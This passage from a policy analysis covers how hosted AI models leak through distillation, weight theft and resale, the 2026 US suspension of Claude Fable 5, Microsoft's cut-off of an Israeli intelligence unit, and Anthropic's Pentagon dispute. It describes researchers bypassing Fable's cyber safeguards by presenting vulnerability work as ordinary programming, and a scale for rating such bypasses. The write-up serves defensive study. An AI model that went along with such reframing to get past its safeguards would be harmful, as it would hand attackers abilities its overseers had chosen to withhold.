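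Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards do not transfer when another developer distils it. It also says its own research found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. Anthropic gives no figures, but the finding is plausible because a student model may already have a good deal of biological knowledge from pretraining, and better general reasoning would help it use that knowledge.

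A White House memo in April also warned about lost guardrails, but it meant the ones that keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Those guardrails have little to do with weapons or cyberattacks.

The student model isn't necessarily unsafe. Its developer can keep the teacher's refusals in the training data, add safety training or run its own classifiers, but the teacher's supplier doesn't control whether the developer does any of this.

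Safeguards on the model being copied can still limit which skills a copier obtains. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.AI allegedly tried to copy cyber skills from Claude Fable 5, but gave up because Fable's safeguards degraded the results. It then turned to another American company's leading model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Anthropic says Z.AI's employees chose these models because they thought the safeguards were weaker. The failed attempt with Fable suggests that classifiers built to stop attackers can also protect specialised abilities from copying, if all the suppliers of comparable models use them.

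### Comparing the three leak paths

A copier can obtain the weights, distil the model or buy access from a reseller. These give it quite different things.

| Leak path | What the copier gets | What it lacks | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft or leak of weights | The complete model, permanently, with trained-in safeguards it can remove | Later versions and the supplier's support | Strong security, few copies, and encrypted weights that run only on attested hardware |
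| Distillation | Some of the abilities, permanently, in a model it controls | The teacher's full range of abilities | Hidden reasoning, limits on volume, detection of linked accounts, and similar defences at other suppliers |
| Resale of access | Use of the complete hosted model until the supplier closes the account | The weights, and any control over the supplier's safeguards | Identity checks, short-lived access keys and repeated bans |

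Stealing the weights gives the copier the most and has to succeed only once. Google warned in September that hackers increasingly target AI assets, including weights, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. Distillation takes longer, leaves evidence on the supplier's computers and has to be repeated when a better teacher model appears. Reselling access gives the copier nothing lasting by itself, but a reseller that saves its customers' conversations can sell them as training data.

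Encrypted weights and attestation protect the model file from theft, but a recipient that can't read the weights can still query the model repeatedly and train another model on its answers. If the logs stay in the recipient's building, the supplier may never find out. To prevent this kind of copying, the approved software would also have to limit the number of requests and hide the model's reasoning.

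Distillation would be harder to detect in a government's accounts than it was in Alibaba's alleged campaign. Three million requests a day from 3,500 accounts is suspicious, but a million civil servants could produce the same number by making three requests each. Inspectors would have to look for other signs, such as a fixed instruction attached to every request or questions unrelated to the user's job.

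The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers so that the answers are less useful for training. That may be reasonable against a fraudulent account, but in a national programme, a hospital wrongly suspected of copying could receive worse answers without knowing it. A recipient government that discovered this would have good reason to stop trusting the supplier.

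An agreement could require the supplier's consent before anyone trains a model on a hosted model's answers, much as nuclear suppliers require consent before a recipient passes on their material. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but they would have to infer distillation from usage records and the behaviour of the model trained this way. If they proved it, the supplier could end the recipient's access to the hosted model, but the recipient would still have the model it had trained.

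## Withdrawal and repair: the suspension of Claude Fable 5

A supplier that discovers copying or another breach of its conditions can close the recipient's account. If its own safeguards are at fault, it can repair them for every user at once. Anthropic used both powers in June 2026, the first because the US government ordered it to. Three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic switched both models off worldwide.

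### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both versions on 9 June. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had spent the preceding weeks attacking Fable's safeguards, and nobody had found a method that unlocked a wide range of cyber abilities. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that an unnamed person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release.

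Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around some of the safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and a source familiar with Anthropic says the company had 90 minutes to comply.

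At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required the company to get a government licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. By 10 p.m. both models were offline for everyone.

### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

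US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The rules exempt lawful permanent residents, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, so Anthropic would have needed to know each user's citizenship and, for non-citizens, their immigration status.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An internet address or a payment card suggests where a user is, but not their nationality. A business customer may employ people of many nationalities, and a program built on the model can pass on requests from people Anthropic never deals with. The company could have started collecting passports, but it could not have collected them in one evening from what it described as hundreds of millions of people. After the order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's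 *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality.

In the government's first relaxation, on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to organisations named in an annex to his letter, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. This avoided the problem of checking every person's citizenship, since Anthropic could check a customer against a list much more easily. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because its users were known. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

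Fable stayed off for several more days. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable on 1 July. In return, the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

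The legal basis for the order was uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it the first time the department had treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as controlled technology. The department had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Anthropic had complied with the order within hours, so it worked before any court could consider whether it was lawful.

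### What the Amazon researchers found

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon paper after Anthropic shared it with her. She believes she was the only outside expert to read it. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused a direct request to look for security problems, but it did much of the same work when the researchers presented the job as ordinary programming. After several manual steps, they had scripts for testing the repairs.

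Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. This may be less of a contradiction than it seems, because a programmer often has to trigger the original flaw to test a repair, and the same few lines can serve as a defensive test or the start of an attack. Moussouris considers the behaviour defensive and thinks removing it would make the model worse at repairing software.

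Moussouris has a professional stake in defenders' access to such tools, but she told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter against the controls. The signatories provide weaker evidence about the fault itself, because Moussouris says her colleagues had not read the paper.

### What worried the government

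The reason Lutnick gave in his letter was a fear that the models could be diverted to military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave a more immediate reason. He said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix or withdraw Fable and that Amodei had refused. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". Anthropic says that the letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence.

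Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and that Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access with it. The claim would matter if true, because a foreign developer could have tried to distil the model as well as use it for attacks, but so far it rests on one outlet's unnamed sources.

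The government had also lost some trust in Anthropic over Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that officials had approved 111 organisations for access, and that Anthropic later told the officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out. The bypass may therefore have set off an action that some officials wanted for other reasons.

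In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He also said other departments had not reviewed the order because it did not need such a review, S&P Global (2026) reported. Outsiders can examine and dispute Anthropic's description of the fault, but they have little of the government's evaluation beyond its conclusion.

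Anthropic objected that a narrow weakness did not justify recalling such a widely used product. It argued that every developer's safeguards have similar weaknesses, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. The company accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a process set out in law and based on technical facts. This is a reasonable objection to the procedure, but whether it also shows that the decision was wrong depends on what the bypass could do.

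### The repair and its price

Anthropic kept the model and trained a better classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model's answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

Blocking 99% of attempts would be less reassuring if an attacker could try without limit. If the rate is exactly 99% and attempts are independent, an attacker has an even chance of getting past the classifier at least once in 69 tries. But because most attempts fail, the host has a chance to notice repeated suspicious requests from one account and close it before the attacker gets through.

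Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that they found both "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's summary is accurate, the department's own researchers thought well of the old safeguards, which the department had treated as inadequate in its order.

The repair is also narrow. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that Fable can still find the flaws in Amazon's report, and that the new filter only detects the request and sends it to Claude Opus 4.8. The filter may not stop techniques that nobody has found yet. Anthropic expects more to appear and has opened a programme for researchers to report them.

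Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how many. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris replies that defenders do such work every day and that most of them will never qualify for Mythos. The government and Anthropic agreed on the repair, and much of the burden falls on these programmers and defenders.

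### The safety margin

Fable blocked the work in Amazon's report because of Anthropic's safety margin, the probably harmless requests that the classifiers refuse as a precaution. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups. It prohibits work such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water system. It also blocks high-risk work that professionals do with permission, such as breaking into a client's network, until it can better confirm who is asking. It allows many low-risk requests, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, but blocks a large fraction of them, and these blocked requests make up most of the margin. It intends to allow plainly harmless work such as debugging, but the margin includes some of that too.

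Anthropic calls a bypass minor if it reaches only into the margin. A more serious bypass unlocks a particular harmful ability, and the most serious, a universal bypass, unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic considers Amazon's finding minor and says nobody had found a universal bypass of Fable by the end of June.

A wide margin can make safeguard failures look more alarming than they are, because an outsider sees only that the model did something it was supposed to refuse. A government that did not know where the margin ended could easily mistake a minor failure for a dangerous one.

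### How serious is a safeguard failure?

The industry had no agreed way to answer this in June. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Raters score each bypass on four criteria and add the scores to get a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
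|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools or weaker models do the same | It gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack the technique works for | One vulnerability | Many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
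| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

If a bypass scores zero for capability gain, raters stop and assign it level 0, however easy or widely known it is. Otherwise, they can raise the final level above the calculated one, for example when no quick repair exists, but they cannot lower it.

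Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw. If a bypass had led a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, it would have given attackers a new capability. The same bypass would score zero for capability gain today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. As open-weight models improve, the same failure in a hosted model will score lower, even if the hosted model has not changed.

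The scale is a sensible way to decide which reports to handle first, but a company with a product to protect helped write it. Amazon's finding would probably have been level 0 under the scale's first rule, assuming Anthropic is right about what other models can do. The scale also measures only what a technique has been shown to unlock, and a government deciding on a Friday evening has to worry about what else the technique might unlock. Independent testers could help find out, if they can test variations of a bypass before the score is final.

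### What did the shutdown prevent?

Anthropic tried to reproduce Amazon's results on less capable models. It says many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit demonstration.

The Kimi result is the most important. The government could in principle have ordered Anthropic and OpenAI to withdraw their hosted models too, and both companies can monitor those models for misuse. But nobody can withdraw or monitor private copies of Kimi K2.7, one of Moonshot's open-weight models.

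Anthropic ran this test to support its side of a dispute with its regulator. The company does not say how many attempts each model needed or how much help it got, and a model that finds a flaw once in fifty tries is less useful than one that finds it every time. The researchers had also used known or planted flaws, so weaker models' success with those does not show that they could match Fable on a subtle, previously unknown flaw. The test supports the narrower conclusion that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere.

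On 18 June, four members of the US House of Representatives from both parties asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether the worrying ability was unique to one developer or also present in unrestricted models, including open-weight ones. An administration official had told Axios that other models did not match Mythos. That could be true of Mythos's full abilities even if Anthropic was right about the much smaller part that the bypass exposed.

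If Anthropic's result holds, the shutdown did almost nothing to keep the demonstrated ability away from attackers, because Opus 4.8 and Kimi stayed online throughout. The strongest remaining justification is that on 12 June nobody outside Anthropic could rule out that a variation of the technique would unlock something worse. That would justify a pause for testing, perhaps of a few days, but the 18 days that the controls lasted are harder to justify. It also does not explain the withdrawal of Mythos, whose vetted users already had fewer safeguards and did not need a bypass.

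The order did give the government influence. Anthropic promised it earlier access to future models and faster reports of safeguard failures. Kessler told Congress that other developers now knew the government had tools to limit a model's spread if they ignored its voluntary process for new releases. These changes may improve safety, but they came more from the threat of withdrawal than from anything Fable's absence prevented.

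But the suspension also hurt users. Axios reported that losing access had weakened the cyber capabilities of allies. Nolan reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals and researchers in the UK had been using Fable. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch". Tom's Hardware noted that while Fable was unavailable, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 had the best score of any accessible model on one test of long office tasks.

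### The same day with an open-weight model

Suppose instead that a developer had published a model's weights on 9 June and learned of a similar fault on 12 June. It could have warned users, trained and published a corrected version, asked Hugging Face and other sites to take down the old one, and asked companies that run the model for paying customers to switch. These steps would have protected people who wanted the repair, and by switching, the hosting companies could also have protected many customers who never thought about it.

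The old copies would have stayed in use. At the download rate of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, people would have downloaded about 300,000 copies in three days. Anyone interested in misuse would also have learned from the announcement of a corrected version that the old one was worth keeping.

Anthropic repaired Fable by fixing a classifier that runs outside the model, so the same repair would not have carried over to an open-weight release. The developer would have had to change the weights instead, and users could have undone that change with further training.

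An export order would have achieved little more against an open-weight model. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that open-weight models have so far escaped export restrictions because nobody can practically contain their distribution after publication. The government therefore used its strictest measure on the kind of model that a developer can still monitor and repair.

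Nobody can recall open weights, which makes a bad copy permanent but also protects innocent users, including defenders, from losing access over someone else's dispute. A hospital running Kimi on its own servers kept its model throughout June, while one that relied on Fable lost it overnight for reasons unrelated to its own conduct.

### Stopping, changing and recovering

The word "recall" suggests that something comes back, as a faulty car returns to the garage. When applied to an AI model, it conflates three powers that a supplier holds to very different degrees.

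A host can stop new use of a model. Anthropic did so worldwide less than five hours after the letter arrived. A host that knows who its users are can also cut off only some of them. Some weeks before the order, the government had asked Anthropic to remove a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic says it did so quickly. An agreement that registered recipients by organisation would let the host withdraw access from one organisation at a time, so a fault or breach in one place need not cut off a whole country.

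A host can also change how a model behaves while people keep using it. Anthropic could have installed its new classifier without taking Fable offline, but Lutnick's order ruled this out in June because it applied to foreign users regardless of the safeguards. An agreement could instead require the host to try a repair first and suspend access only if independent testers found that the repair had failed or that the danger was too great to wait for one.

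No supplier can recover what users have already learned or made. People had used Fable for three days before the shutdown, and they kept any code, lists of flaws or answers they had saved. Anthropic could likewise close the telecommunications company's account, but the company would still have its records of any flaws it had found in other people's software.

Logs can limit this damage but not undo it. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable, partly to study bypasses. It could search those records for the technique in Amazon's report, see which flaws the model had revealed and warn the software's owners. If it deleted data after exactly 30 days, it had until 9 July to examine requests from the day of release.

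## Use restrictions on governments: Microsoft in Israel and Anthropic at the Pentagon

Under an international bargain, a supplier might have to cut off governments, which can hide what they do and retaliate far more effectively than ordinary customers. Two disputes have tested suppliers' use restrictions on governments. In September 2025, Microsoft ended some services to an Israeli military unit that had reportedly used them to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. In 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

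### The phone calls on Azure

Israel's Ministry of Defense buys software, AI services such as translation, and storage on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) described this as a standard commercial relationship, in which the ministry had to follow the same rules as any other customer. The rules require human oversight and access controls. They also forbid using the services to harm people, which read literally would exclude much of what an army does. The company was clearer about mass surveillance of civilians, saying in August that its standard terms prohibit storing phone calls obtained that way.

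Microsoft also reported in May that it had reviewed the ministry's use with the help of an outside firm. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and found no evidence that the ministry had broken the terms.

On 6 August the Guardian reported that the Israeli military was keeping a huge archive of Palestinian calls on Azure. *Israel/OPT* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) describes a system that collected millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank for Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief*, the unit had stored calls in a "customised and segregated area" of Azure since 2022. Leaked documents mentioned 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, though it is unclear how much belonged to Unit 8200. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that officers had used the calls to prepare airstrikes.

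If these dates are right, the archive had existed for about three years when reporters revealed it, and Microsoft had missed it in its own review three months earlier.

### What Microsoft could and could not see

Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. The investigators did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises customers that it will not read their content in this type of investigation. They worked from Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These showed that the ministry had used Azure storage in the Netherlands, as well as AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's report. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the newspaper had sources with information the company could not access.

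Microsoft's lack of visibility was partly a matter of policy, because it ran the servers but had promised not to look at what was on them. A host's technical ability to monitor is therefore of little use if it has promised a government customer the same privacy as everyone else. Microsoft also cannot see software that customers run on their own machines, or the cloud services that the Israeli government buys from other companies. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) notes that the finished investigation leaves open what exactly the unit stored and how it used the material.

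Local staff might have known more. The Decoder cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes that Microsoft investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open with headquarters about the ministry's work. The subsidiary's head and several managers left in 2026. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* doesn't mention the departures, but says the company will review how it oversees employees' security clearances in some foreign countries. The review may be important because an employee with a clearance could know about a forbidden use and be legally barred from reporting it to headquarters.

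The company also promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts and opened an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. Both measures are sensible, but they still depend on someone knowing what the customer is doing and being willing to report it.

### Fifty days

On 25 September, 50 days after the article, Microsoft disabled specified subscriptions, cutting off the unit's use of certain cloud storage and AI services. It kept the ministry as a customer and continued its work on Israel's cybersecurity. It had given the ministry a chance to show that the use complied with the terms, but Microsoft's final report does not include the ministry's answer.

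By then Unit 8200 had probably moved the archive. It appeared to have transferred the data out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's first article, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's digest of the newspaper's follow-up report. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian, so whether Amazon received it is uncertain. Amazon and Google already supplied Nimbus, the Israeli government's cloud programme, in which Microsoft has no part.

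The cut-off may have slowed the unit and deprived it of some useful tools, but there is no sign that it ended the surveillance. A hosted AI model would give a supplier more power than a storage account does, because a customer can copy its files to another cloud but not the model.

### Anthropic's two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed.

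The department's contractors had agreed to a looser usage policy than the one for Anthropic's commercial customers. It allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing this policy. It delivered a version called Claude Gov to the department or a contractor, and after that it could not read the requests, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov includes a tool that gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the tool can't block anything. In practice the arrangement was closer to a licensed copy than to hosted access.

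In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on its own AI platform, GenAI.mil, and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a similar clause for every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet control lethal weapons reliably and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

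Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the department's many other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the declaration would imply that Claude is a danger to national security, while using the Act would imply that it is essential. Amodei refused on 26 February.

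### The supply chain label

More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, even outside their military work. The formal letter arrived on 4 March. It was based on a law Congress had passed to keep adversaries from sabotaging sensitive military computer systems. CGTN (2026) reported that no American company had publicly received the designation before.

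The department's whole justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during an operation, wanted a role in approving operational decisions and had become hostile through the press. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

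The memo also criticized Anthropic because its leaders had questioned a use of Claude during active operations. An executive had made a comment to a software vendor, and Amodei had assured the department that the company had no objection. A supplier that can't see how a government uses its model can do little except ask, and the department treated the question as evidence of risk.

### Two courts, two results

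The department had issued separate designations under two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first designation in March, and the government appealed, as Anthropic (2026) noted in a filing. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could reach into a deployed model, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Axios, 2026) predicted that the government would appeal this ruling too.

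The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed the second designation and sided with the government. In April it declined to suspend the designation because it did not want to manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility.

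Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, even if it couldn't alter a copy already in use. Anthropic argued that the law required malicious intent, but the majority disagreed. The majority also cited occasions when the model had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had since resolved them. In one case described in the California record, the model refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version.

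A supplier can enforce a restriction without monitoring the customer by training the model to refuse or by keeping control of updates. The D.C. Circuit counted both as reasons to regard the supplier as a risk, which creates a difficulty for anyone who wants enforceable limits.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the second designation stands, and federal contractors that rely on Claude face legal risk.

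Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said the company's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, restrictions far broader than the two limits in the court record.

### What it takes to hold a government to a limit

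A restriction on a government's use of a model works only if someone detects breaches, the supplier is willing to act on them, and the government cannot retaliate or switch suppliers. Neither Microsoft's case in Israel nor Anthropic's at the Pentagon met all three conditions.

| Requirement | Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Anthropic and the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody detects a breach | Partly met. Reporters found the archive after about three years | Not met. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, and no breach is known |
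| The supplier is willing to act | Met, but late and only for some services | Met. Anthropic gave up the contract rather than the two limits |
| The customer cannot retaliate or switch | Half met. No known retaliation, but the data moved within days | Not met. The department did both |

Detection in the Israeli case depended on people with secret knowledge being willing to talk to journalists. A government that controls its press and frightens its officials would be much less likely to be exposed this way. An agreement can't rely on leaks, because it would then work worst in the countries where suppliers have most reason to worry.

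A supplier's willingness to refuse a government depends partly on how much business it can afford to lose. Microsoft gave up part of one customer's business, and its own employees had pressed it to act. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars or even billions. It survived, and investors valued it at almost $2 trillion when it listed its shares in November, but a smaller company might well have agreed to the Pentagon's demands. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Other suppliers will have noticed that risk, whatever the courts finally decide.

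The Pentagon could threaten to leave Anthropic because it had another supplier. OpenAI announced a deal with the department at about the time Anthropic lost its own. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater". The department gave itself six months to switch, and CNBC reported that the military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. Other parts of the government kept seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Having a model that was hard to replace gave Anthropic some leverage, but not enough to keep its terms.

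A foreign government has no such legal power over an American company. It could still ban the company's products, seize its data centres or pressure its local staff. A supplier worried about these measures would need its own government's backing.

### Should a company have a say?

The US government holds that the decision belongs to elected leaders. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that "military authority and operational control" belong to the president and the department, "not a tech company". The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war should rest with officials accountable to the president and the public, and that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

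This argument has some merit. Voters can remove a government and courts can restrain it, but neither can choose a software company's chief executive. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, a commander would have reason to object. Lawfare observed after Microsoft's decision that private suppliers can now use "kill switches" to limit state surveillance. Another company could use one against a programme that has broad democratic support.

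Anthropic's reply is that the government doesn't have to buy its model. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit in May that the department could go without the model if it did not meet the department's needs. A company that states its limits before the sale isn't commanding troops, and it may know better than the buyer where its product fails. This is a good argument against the designation, which went much further than ending a contract. The argument is weaker if only a few companies make models of this quality and all of them set the same limit, because their terms would then amount to a policy that no legislature had passed. It also offers little help to an army that already depends on the model, although a fixed notice period and help with switching would reduce that problem.

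The government's standard of lawful use also has a weakness: the customer can change the law, or the law may not have caught up with the technology, as Amodei argued about surveillance. This weakness is much worse between states, because an agreement that allowed all lawful uses would permit whatever the recipient's parliament or ruler made legal. Microsoft relied on its own terms, not Israeli law, when it disabled the subscriptions.

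### From terms of service to treaty duties

A treaty would answer the objection about unelected companies because the government itself would have accepted the limit, much as buyers of nuclear technology pledge to use it peacefully. The government could not then cite its domestic law as an excuse for breaking the treaty, because the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties expressly forbids this.

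A treaty would also change who decides whether a breach has happened. Microsoft wrote the rule, investigated the customer and chose the penalty. A state would be unlikely to accept a foreign company or a rival government in that role. The parties would have to name a joint commission, arbitrators or an international inspectorate and agree to its authority in advance, because international courts generally can't hear a case against a state that has not consented.

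Such a body would need better evidence than Microsoft had. Records of storage and AI use may be enough for a company to stop serving a customer, but they are weak evidence for a public finding that a state broke its commitments, because any large archive could produce similar bills. A treaty can require the recipient to keep logs, open them to inspectors and protect officials who report a breach. The recipient would still worry about exposing its secrets, as it would with any monitoring of its requests.

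The greatest advantage of a treaty is that states could agree that none of their companies would serve an agency suspended for a breach. Microsoft could withhold only its own services, and Unit 8200 could look for another supplier. Under such a treaty, a suspended agency would have few alternatives besides open-weight models and suppliers in countries outside the agreement.

Suspending the whole agreement would be a much cruder penalty. The Vienna Convention allows a state to do this after a serious breach by the other side, but a recipient that had promised restraint in exchange for access would probably then consider itself free of its promises. Suspending a single agency's access would carry less of that risk.

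Speed is a problem for any such procedure. Microsoft took 50 days, and the data was gone within the first few. An international panel would probably take longer, so inspectors would need the power to freeze an account and preserve its records while the panel considered the case. A defence ministry would fear such a freeze in wartime, for the reason the Pentagon gave. The parties could avoid much of this conflict by excluding military agencies from access, though inspectors would then have to detect military use through civilian accounts.

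The supplier's own conduct would also come up in the negotiations. Hegseth's January order requires the Pentagon's AI contracts to allow any lawful use. An American negotiator who asked a foreign defence ministry to accept tighter limits, and inspectors to check compliance, would have to explain why the Pentagon does not accept the same limits.

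## Conditions between states: nuclear cooperation agreements and AI chip licences

Since the 1950s, the United States has supplied reactors, fuel and nuclear know-how to countries that promised not to use them to make bombs. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires a formal agreement first, and the United States has made about 26 of them. The closest equivalent in AI dates from 2025, when the US government began letting companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia buy large numbers of advanced chips if they meet its terms.

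### What section 123 requires

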